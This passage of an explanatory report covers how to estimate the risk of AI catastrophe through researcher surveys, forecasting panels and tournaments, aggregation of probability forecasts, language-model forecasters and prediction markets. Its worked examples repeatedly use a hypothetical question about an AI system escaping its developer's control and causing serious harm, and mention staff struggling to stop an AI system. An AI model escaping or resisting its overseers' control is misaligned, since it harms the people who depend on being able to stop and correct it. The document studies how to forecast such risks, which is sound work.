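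AI Impacts also reports that different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates. Similar rates don't rule out bias, because two logos could attract different people in equal numbers. One commenter on the forum post *2022 ai expert survey results* argues that there is no good way to measure the bias from a particular logo or invitation wording. That is fair once a survey is over, but an organiser who plans ahead can put different logos on random halves of the invitations and compare the answers as well as the response rates.

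A more direct check is to randomly pick 300 of the people who didn't reply, offer them $200 each and ask them a single question. If 200 answer and 25% of them put the risk at 10% or more, the estimate for everyone is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 27%. This would cost $40,000, less than half the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts paid respondents. The 100 people who still don't answer leave some doubt, but far less than the original 17,000 non-respondents did.

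### Framing and funders

Critics also object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist.

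The second complaint has merit. In the London survey, which did not define artificial general intelligence, 51% agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. When a question assumes that such machines will arrive, a sizeable minority of researchers may therefore be answering about a world they don't expect. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that the machines ever arrive, and a 10% chance of extinction if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 5%, so quoting the 10% as the overall risk would double it. AI Impacts avoids this problem by also asking for the chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with no condition attached. The median answer was also 5%.

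The first complaint is harder to settle. AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. That reduces the risk that the order of the questions made respondents anxious, but it does not answer O'Donovan and colleagues, who object to asking for forecasts at all. They say the survey treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. A median can conceal that variation. The mean answer to the unconditional question was 16.2%, over three times the median, so a minority gave very high numbers. But that is a reason to publish the full spread of answers, which a probability question can provide.

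Some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants results that please its funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes on payments that reduce bias. The first point is unconvincing, because the critics are worried about easy money from sympathetic funders. The better defence is that AI Impacts has published its questions and hardly changed them since 2016, so critics can check them for slant or rerun the survey with different ones.

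### Why an open question gives a different picture

The London team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in only 3.4% of 3,718 answers, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The team had separate codes for worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Some answers had more than one code, so at least one of the three came up in at most 8.4% of answers.

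| Survey | Invited | Replies analysed | Question about grave risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Field, published January 2025 | 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

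Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the London team's own summary, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". That is too strong, because the open question asks people for their greatest worry, while a probability question asks how likely a single event is. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and ranked it as their second worry, the result would be 0% on the open question and 5% on the probability question, even though everyone had answered both sincerely. The 3.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many researchers take extinction seriously, and the 5% median does not show how many worry about it.

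It is still odd to believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fake news, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. Some researchers may regard extinction as too remote or too far outside their control to dwell on. Others may have typed 5% just to mean "unlikely", in which case their answer to the open question is the better guide to what they think. It would help to separate these explanations if the same people were asked both questions, in random order, and those who gave 5% or more but named a different worry were then asked why.

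The London team treats its answers as a record of what researchers worry about, not as predictions. That is the right use for an open question, which is good for finding concerns the organiser did not think to list (1.1% of the London answers were about low-quality AI content flooding the internet) but cannot produce a probability.

Answers to agree-or-disagree statements can mislead when quoted selectively. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a campaigner on either side could quote one figure and leave out the other.

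Field's recruitment does not seem to have skewed the results much. AI safety researchers were about 9% of respondents, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship. On a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the average response to "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13. Without the safety researchers it would be about 3.3, which is still close to neutral. Field also found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and infers that safety advocates should explain those ideas better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about them, so the worry may have come first.

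Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models. A slim majority could result from a small difference in reply rates between supporters and opponents. With a figure of 55%, for example, the true share would be half if supporters of a slowdown were 1.22 times as likely to reply as opponents, and 45% if they were 1.5 times as likely. News coverage of the subject was heavy that autumn, which gives people with strong views more reason to answer.

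The wording also combines two policies, and someone who wants slightly slower releases may strongly oppose a halt. The result may not reflect a sudden change of mind, either. When Field asked when humanity should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, 42% said eventually but not soon and 7% said never, which is already about half. Anyone who quotes the 2026 figure as the view of AI researchers in general should first check the original report for the number of people invited, the response rate and the exact options.

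### Asking the same people again

When a survey recruits new people each time, its results may change because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. For example, researchers' predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved by 13 years in the year when AI Impacts' survey grew from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, and a significance test made chance an unlikely explanation for the shift. Surveying the same people again would still be a cleaner test. A commenter on *2022 ai expert survey results* contrasts AI Impacts' survey with a 2019 survey by another team, which did return to some earlier respondents.

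The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is built around surveying its 339 experts in repeated waves. The institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions, so readers can compare answers across groups as well as over time. The ninth wave closed in June 2026 after being open for just over three weeks.

Panellists give reasons as well as numbers. The median expert in that wave gave a 25% chance by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034, that a government would restrict the initial release of an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who expected an early restriction cited EU AI Act enforcement powers due to take effect in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Ordinary surveys rarely show the reasons behind a forecast, which also give the organiser ideas for the next wave's questions.

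A standing panel is still subject to non-response bias, which can enter at recruitment. People who agree to forecast for months are probably more interested in AI's future than colleagues who refuse, and the opinions of those who refuse are unknown. A panel of this size is also too small to represent every researcher.

Members also drop out as the burden adds up. Even at half an hour a wave, nine waves take four and a half hours, so an organiser should pay for every wave and keep each one short. If 95% of members return each time, only 66% are left by the ninth wave, compared with 85% if 98% return. In LEAP's 2025 wave on science, 277 of the 339 experts (82%) answered.

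Dropout can change the result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 55 panellists put a risk at 2% and 45 put it at 10%. The median is 2%. If 15 of the less worried group leave, 40 remain against 45, and the median jumps to 10%. The organiser can catch this by publishing the change among people who answered both waves next to the overall figure. It's also worth occasionally asking a small group of newcomers the same questions, because months of forecasting may change how panellists think about AI.

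The repeated design also lets the institute track accuracy, because LEAP asks about events in the next few years as well as distant catastrophes. Calibration is easy to check because the experts give dates. If well-calibrated experts answer forty questions in the form of the one about government restrictions, about ten of the events should have happened by the dates to which they gave a 25% chance. After several years a panel can have a record that a one-off survey never will, and the organiser can see whether the experts who were right about the near term give higher or lower estimates of catastrophe.

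## Collecting scored probability forecasts and combining them

A standing panel like LEAP gradually builds a record of who was right, and a prediction poll uses that record. Much of the evidence that this works comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), 86.2% of the project's best combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. These combined forecasts were 60% better than the simple average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone and without training.

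### Running the poll

The organiser recruits forecasters, trains them, and collects a probability from each before anyone sees another's forecast. The training teaches habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. For the running question of whether an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause serious harm by the end of 2029, a forecaster might count the published incidents that came close, then adjust for how fast AI is changing.

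After the first answers, the organiser may put people into teams. The Good Judgment Project assigned forecasters to conditions at random, so it could separate each condition's effect from the traits of people who would choose it. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters benefited from probability training and collaborative teams, spent more time deliberating and updating, and thought in more open-minded ways. A model combining all these factors has a correlation of 0.64 with people's accuracy, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. An organiser therefore has to score forecasters to find the best ones, because a questionnaire can't identify them.

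Scores should reward people for updating early. Suppose a question about whether any developer will report an escape stays open for 100 days, and a developer reports one on the last day. A forecaster who said 15% for the first 60 days and 40% for the last 40 has an average Brier score of 0.6 × 0.7225 + 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.58. Someone who stayed at 15% throughout scores 0.72, which is worse. If the days before a person's first answer don't count, people can wait until the outcome is nearly obvious and still score very well. A simple fix is to give latecomers the group's median score for the days they missed.

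Average scores are a poor way to rank forecasters because questions differ in difficulty, and someone who answers only the easy ones will score well. It is fairer to compare each person's score with the median participant's on the same question and day. Prizes should also depend on score rather than rank. If only the top three win money, a forecaster in the middle of the table may have the best chance of winning by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

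The Good Judgment Project called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and moved them into elite teams. AI Impacts reports that they typically stayed in the top 2%. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about one in fifty would have stayed there.

### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five people have answered the running question. The table shows each person's past average Brier score, the days since their last update, and a weight, explained in the next paragraphs.

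| Forecaster | Probability | Log-odds | Past Brier score | Days since update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | −3.89 | 0.20 | 60 | 1.25 |
| B | 3% | −3.48 | 0.10 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 5% | −2.94 | 0.125 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 10% | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 30% | −0.85 | 0.20 | 30 | 2.5 |

The mean is 10%, and E's forecast accounts for six of those ten percentage points. The median is 5%. If E had said 90%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay at 5%.

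A compromise is to average the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at 50% and negative below it. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds. The five log-odds average −2.67, and converting back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) gives 6.5%.

The organiser can then weight people by past accuracy and by recency. One simple weight is

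w = (1/B) × 0.5^(d/30)

where B is the person's past Brier score and d is the number of days since their last update, so a forecast loses half its weight every 30 days. The weighted average of the log-odds is −2.61, or 6.8%. The weights barely change the result in this case, because the two least accurate forecasters sit at opposite ends.

The last step, extremising, pushes the combined answer away from 50%. The organiser multiplies the weighted average by a number a greater than 1:

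L* = a × (Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

With a = 1.5, the result is −3.92, or 1.9%, which is lower than any of the five answers.

Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds together and get (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or 98.6%, so the average of 70% is much too low. If all five had read the same report, however, 70% would be correct. The right exponent a is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and real groups usually fall somewhere between. To choose a, the organiser tries different values on resolved questions and checks the best one on questions left out of the fitting.

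In the IARPA tournament, this kind of adjustment decided the contest. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes the winner as whoever found the fastest ways to push probabilities towards 0 and 1 without heavy penalties for being confidently wrong. Who is in the group still matters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters'.

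Extremising is much riskier for rare events, because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point. Nobody starts at 50% on whether an AI will escape and cause a billion dollars in damage. If the five forecasters all started from a base rate of 1%, their evidence moved them up, and pooling it should move them further up. The general formula is

L* = L₀ + a × (L̄ − L₀)

where L̄ is the weighted average and L₀ is the log-odds of the starting point. For a 1% base rate, L₀ is −4.60, and the same five answers with the same a give 16.5%. The choice between two defensible starting points has changed the estimate almost ninefold.

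Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A value of the extremising parameter *a* that worked on elections and wars is therefore a poor guide to AI catastrophes. Until an organiser has enough resolved rare-event questions to fit *a* properly, it is safer to publish the median and the log-odds average without extremising.

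### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main test of these methods on AI risk is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Published summaries disagree on whether it had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse, but only 89 superforecasters and 80 experts is consistent with the reported dropout. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the study's two versions, the journal article reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. A reader's comment under the institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

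The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and finally they showed each team the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words in all. Everyone answered questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also got a random selection from 45 questions with nearer deadlines.

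Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For deadlines too distant to score, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The median answers on AI, which Karger gave to Rodriguez and Harris, were far apart on harm and closer on technology:

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
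| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Global economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |

Experts do not exaggerate every small probability. They and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record provides a base rate. The two groups differed on what advanced AI would do to the world, for which there is no such record.

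Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants were offered money for good arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be embarrassed by a bad score. This explanation fits well with the finding that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

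The format may be part of the reason estimates barely moved. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details, and another wanted calls instead of comment threads. But the institute's 2023 project with 22 people did include video calls, and their estimates barely moved either. *Deep Analysis* also quotes the journal article as acknowledging that dropping full anonymity after the first stage may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

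Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement treat AI risk as a priority. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' median is too high. The gap between experts and superforecasters in general may therefore be wider or narrower than the gap in the tournament.

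### Scoring the first 38 questions

On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate of these groups. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

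Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts) and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
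|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four questions are not independent, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, affected all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four count as a single question, the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1.

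The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were more so. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The groups' similar overall accuracy therefore hides errors in opposite directions, because experts tended to expect faster change in both AI and climate technology. There is some reason to favour the experts' forecasts about AI, but the evidence comes from only a handful of related questions.

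The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. But it did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended current trends, and individual forecasters did not beat even one that assumed nothing would change. Those algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that always predicts no change would score just as well until a catastrophe happened.

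### Whether near-term accuracy says anything about the long run

Forecasters' answers to near-term questions are scored in the hope that people who are right about the next three years will also be better judges of the next eighty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using ordinary tournaments for short-run events that might lead to a catastrophe, and new kinds of tournament for the long-run debates. The 2022 data give this hope little support. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

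This result rules out a strong pattern in which the best forecasters were clearly the least worried, or the most, but near-term skill could still matter. With at most 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is at least 0.15 either way. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real link look weaker. And the worried and unworried participants had made similar short-run forecasts, so their scores would have been similar whatever happened.

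A survey of a different group, described by Epoch AI, found much the same over a single year. Its 421 respondents, mostly junior and already worried about AI, forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They underestimated revenue by much more, expecting three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue when the companies reached $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

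The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and some divide the two groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would only slightly favour the superforecasters' forecast.

### Language models as forecasters

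Human forecasters are slow and expensive and lose interest easily, so several teams have built systems that use language models to make forecasts. These systems are hard to test fairly, because if a developer scores one on questions that have already resolved, its training data or web searches may contain the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which makes a disputed claim to match superforecasters, discusses this problem of foreknowledge.

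ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks about events that have not yet happened. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and half from prediction platforms. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the organisers built the 2024 human baseline by drawing up 200 questions, giving each person a random 20, and combining the answers. A model that matches the baseline has therefore matched a group's combined forecast, which is harder than matching one superforecaster.

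In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear 41% of the time by chance. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. The tests don't rule out a small difference.

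Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised objections before this result. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the humans answered in 2024 and the models now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. It adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the mark by luck.

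The objection about data is now weaker because Cassi's system also ranks above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which depend more on judgment. Luck is also a poor explanation for the 17 entries that were ahead on data questions in the provisional rankings, though entries from the same developer are hardly independent. The objection about the old baseline still holds. The institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

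Metaculus, a forecasting site, also found contrary evidence when it compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of its best bots. The humans won all four quarterly rounds from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and as of May 2026 they still led individual bots on the site's running leaderboard. Overall, the most plausible reading is that AI has reached parity on short-term questions like those in ForecastBench, or probably soon will. That is early compared with the forecasts in a LEAP survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the baseline by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

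The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of AI-related catastrophes, biological and cyber disasters and other harms. Every week, each model runs its own searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. No human panel could answer so many questions every week. Because the wording of the questions stays the same, a sudden jump in the estimates is worth investigating.

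The level of AIRO's estimates deserves less trust than the changes in them. ForecastBench shows that models do well on questions that resolve soon, but the 2022 tournament found no link between that skill and views on long-run risk. The models were probably also trained on many of the same published expert surveys, so their agreement with one another, or with the experts, is weak evidence. Extremising their combined answer would count the same evidence several times.

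Models like these also cannot supply unpublished information. A model that searches the web can find an incident report after a company releases it, but not an unreported incident, such as staff needing two hours to stop an AI system last month. A company could run a forecasting system on its own internal records, but outsiders would have to trust the company to report the forecast honestly.

The organiser can compare insiders' forecasts with one made from public information. Suppose a model ensemble gives 3% for the running question and the median insider gives 9%, about three times the odds. The gap might reflect what the insiders know, or they may just be more pessimistic in general. To tell these apart, the organiser can ask the same insiders about risks on which they have no inside information, such as nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended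 to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If the insiders' odds for nuclear war are also about three times the models', their 9% on AI probably contains little private information.

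## Using a prediction market for AI dangers

Traders in a prediction market determine how much weight their views get by how much they stake, whereas the organiser of a prediction poll decides each forecaster's weight. The two methods have been about equally accurate on political questions that resolve within months. Contracts on AI dangers are harder to price because few people trade them, they can take years to pay out, and nobody could collect if humanity went extinct.

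### Two ways to run a market

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a public list of offers. On the running question of whether an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause serious harm by the end of 2029, suppose one trader offers to buy "yes" contracts at 4 cents and another offers to sell them at 9 cents. If a newcomer accepts the 9-cent offer, the exchange takes 9 cents from them and 91 cents from the seller, holds the dollar until the question resolves, and pays it to whoever was right. Someone who thinks the probability is 7% has no reason to accept either offer. They can post their own, but the last traded price won't change until someone accepts an offer, and that price may be weeks old.

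An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side. It raises the price when people buy and lowers it when they sell. The best-known version uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, designed by the economist Robin Hanson. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) starts from an ordinary scoring rule and lets anyone replace the current probability with their own. That person collects the score the new probability earns and pays the score the old one would have earned. Traders therefore profit when they move the probability towards the truth and lose when they move it away.

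In practice traders see this as buying and selling contracts. Let q_yes and q_no be the number of contracts outstanding on each side, and let b be a number that the sponsor chooses. The program keeps a running total, which *LOPMM* (2026) gives in general form and which for a yes-or-no question is

C = b × ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

The price of a yes contract that pays $1 is

price = e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

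A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. Buying all at once costs the same as buying in small steps.

Suppose the sponsor sets b at 1,000 and opens the running question at 5%, by starting q_yes at 0 and q_no at 2,944. A trader who believes the probability is 10% buys yes contracts until the price reaches 10 cents:

- Before the trade, C = 1,000 × ln(1 + 19) = $2,996.
- The trader buys 747 contracts, and C becomes 1,000 × ln(2.11 + 19) = $3,050.
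- The trader pays the difference of $54, or about 7 cents a contract.

If the question resolves yes, the trader receives $747, a profit of $693. If it resolves no, the trader loses the $54. A trader who believes the probability is 10% expects to make 0.1 × 693 − 0.9 × 54, or about $21. Moving the price only to 8% would bring an expected $18, and moving it to 12% would bring $19, so traders do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

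That $21 is poor pay for an afternoon of research. Setting b at 10,000 would multiply it by ten, but would do the same to the cost of moving the price and to the sponsor's possible losses. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(n) on a question with n outcomes that all start equally likely. With two outcomes and b at 1,000, that is $693. If the market instead opens at 5%, the sponsor can lose up to $2,996 if the event happens but only $51 if it does not, so a sponsor who believes the 5% expects to lose at most about $200. Hanson shows that opening at the sponsor's honest estimate minimizes this expected loss.

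Hanson's rule also suits conditional questions, which help to break down disagreements about AI. A bet on one event given another doesn't change the price of the second event. For example, a trader could bet that rapid progress would lead to a harmful escape without changing the market's probability of rapid progress. Adding such combinations doesn't increase the sponsor's subsidy, but it requires a great deal of computation when there are many events.

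### How markets compare with polls

The best evidence on how markets compare with polls comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper led by Pavel Atanasov, reports that the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to order-book markets or prediction polls and scored both on 261 events over two seasons. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But polls in which people worked in teams beat the markets once the organisers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

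A simple mean is easy to beat, so the markets' better accuracy is little evidence that trading draws out better judgments. The project tested this more directly by making 535 traders state a probability before every order, on 113 questions, which gave two forecasts from the same people with the same information. The prices were clearly more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. Using only the most recent fifth of the stated probabilities closed part of the gap, and weighting people by their record closed the rest. After extremising, the stated probabilities were slightly ahead, though chance could explain the difference. Averaging them with the prices beat the prices alone, so the traders had information that the prices did not reflect.

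The order book was part of the markets' problem. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a season in which the project randomly assigned traders to either an order book or an automated market maker. The automated market was more accurate, and the order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. The following season, the project compared automated markets with team polls, testing each with a group of superforecasters and a much larger group of ordinary forecasters.

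| Comparison | Questions | People | Brier scores (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and stated probabilities from the same traders | 113 | 535 | Prices 0.227; plain average 0.283; weighted and extremised 0.210 |
| Order book and automated market maker | 147 | about 1,340 | Order book 0.245; automated 0.211 |
| Ordinary forecasters | 136 | 404 in the market, 430 in polls | Market 0.215; polls 0.203 |
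| Elite forecasters | 136 | 122 in the market, 139 in polls | Market 0.173; polls 0.156 |

These scores count both the yes and the no side, so a constant answer of 50% earns 0.5. The gap between markets and polls in the last two rows is small enough to be chance. Choosing elite forecasters improved the score about three times as much as choosing polls over markets. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because most elite forecasters chose their own system or stayed in the one they knew. Still, an organiser with a limited budget should prioritise finding good forecasters over choosing between a market and a poll. Polls are better at identifying good forecasters among ordinary participants. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large lucky bet can give someone a high rank for the season.

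Forecasts of scientific replications are closer to the expert judgments that AI risk calls for. In several projects, researchers answered a survey and then traded on whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when another team repeated the study. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings. Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the average survey answer, so the organisers would have learned nearly as much from the survey alone.

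Markets predict only slightly better than polls, even where trading is heaviest. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that the Las Vegas betting market predicted the final margin of American football games 3% better than a three-parameter statistical model and 1% better than a poll of enthusiasts.

None of this evidence comes from questions like those about AI danger. The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about geopolitics and stayed open for a median of 82 days, and forecasts of football games resolve within a week. In the experiment with the 535 traders, prices were more accurate than stated probabilities just before a question resolved, but less accurate when the outcome was months away. Simple arithmetic suggests that the price of a contract that settles in ten years could be badly wrong.

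### What a long wait does to a price

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, and safe bonds pay 5% a year. A dollar in bonds grows to 1.05¹⁰, or about $1.63, over those ten years. Call this growth factor G, the true probability p, and the current market price x.

A trader who buys yes pays x now and expects to receive p in ten years. Bonds would have turned x into xG, so buying yes makes sense only if

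p > xG, which means x < p / G = 0.02 / 1.63 = 1.2%

A trader who buys no pays 1 − x and expects to receive 1 − p. This beats bonds only if

1 − p > (1 − x)G, which means x > 1 − (1 − p) / G = 1 − 0.98 / 1.63 = 39.8%

Nobody gains by correcting a price between 1.2% and 39.8%. At 20%, for example, the contract costs ten times what it should, but a trader who buys "no" at 80 cents expects 98 cents back, a return of only 2% a year. They might hope to sell earlier at a profit, but that requires other traders to push the price down, and those traders face the same low return. People who already hold contracts would do better to close their positions and buy bonds. The market would then still display the last price, even though hardly anybody held a contract.

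The width of this range is 1 − 1/G, which depends on the interest rate and the wait but not on the probability. For an event with a 2% chance, it grows as follows:

| Years until payout | Prices that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% to 6.7% |
| 3.5 (the running question, from January 2027 to June 2030) | 1.7% to 17.4% |
| 10 | 1.2% to 39.8% |
| 24 (a 2050 deadline) | 0.6% to 69.6% |

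The median estimate among LEAP's experts was a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. A market price of 60% on the same event would be consistent with that estimate.

The calculation assumes traders who pay no fees and care only about average returns. Fees widen the range, as does any doubt that the platform will exist in ten years. The price is also more likely to be near the top of the range than the bottom. A yes contract costs little and could pay a lot, which appeals to people who enjoy a gamble, while a no contract ties up a lot of money for a small gain.

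### Bets that cannot pay the winner

Extinction contracts have a further problem, because only the "no" side can ever collect. A "no" contract pays in every future in which its holder is alive to spend the money, so holders value it like a bond. At 5% interest, a bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so traders will buy "no" only when the "yes" price is above 39 cents. Below that, the price is not evidence of anyone's beliefs, because someone who puts the risk at 1% would trade the same way as someone who puts it at 30%.

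Catastrophes that leave survivors still distort prices, though less. If a tenth of humanity has died, the exchange may have closed, and a dollar may buy much less than today. If traders expected a dollar to be worth half as much to them after a catastrophe, they would price a 2% risk at about 1%, even ignoring interest. Scarcity could instead make a dollar more valuable to survivors, which would raise the price. An organiser cannot tell from the price which of these adjustments traders have made.

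### Interest, indicators and loans

The simplest remedy for the long wait is to pay interest on stakes. Suppose the exchange puts each dollar it holds into bonds and gives the winner the proceeds. If bonds multiply money by G, a trader who pays x for a yes contract and puts its probability at p expects pG, while bonds would give xG, so buying yes is worthwhile whenever x is below p. This works only if the exchange pays the full bond rate. If it pays 4% while bonds pay 5%, a trader who puts the probability at 2% gains nothing by correcting a ten-year price between 1.8% and 10.9%. Traders who expect rapid AI progress may also think they can do much better than bonds by buying shares in AI companies. For someone who expects 10% a year elsewhere, a contract that earns 5% leaves the range of uncorrected prices almost as wide as it would be with no interest. Interest does not help with extinction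 either, because nobody could collect on yes. At any yes price above zero, the no side would earn more than bonds in every outcome where traders survive, so the yes price should fall to zero.

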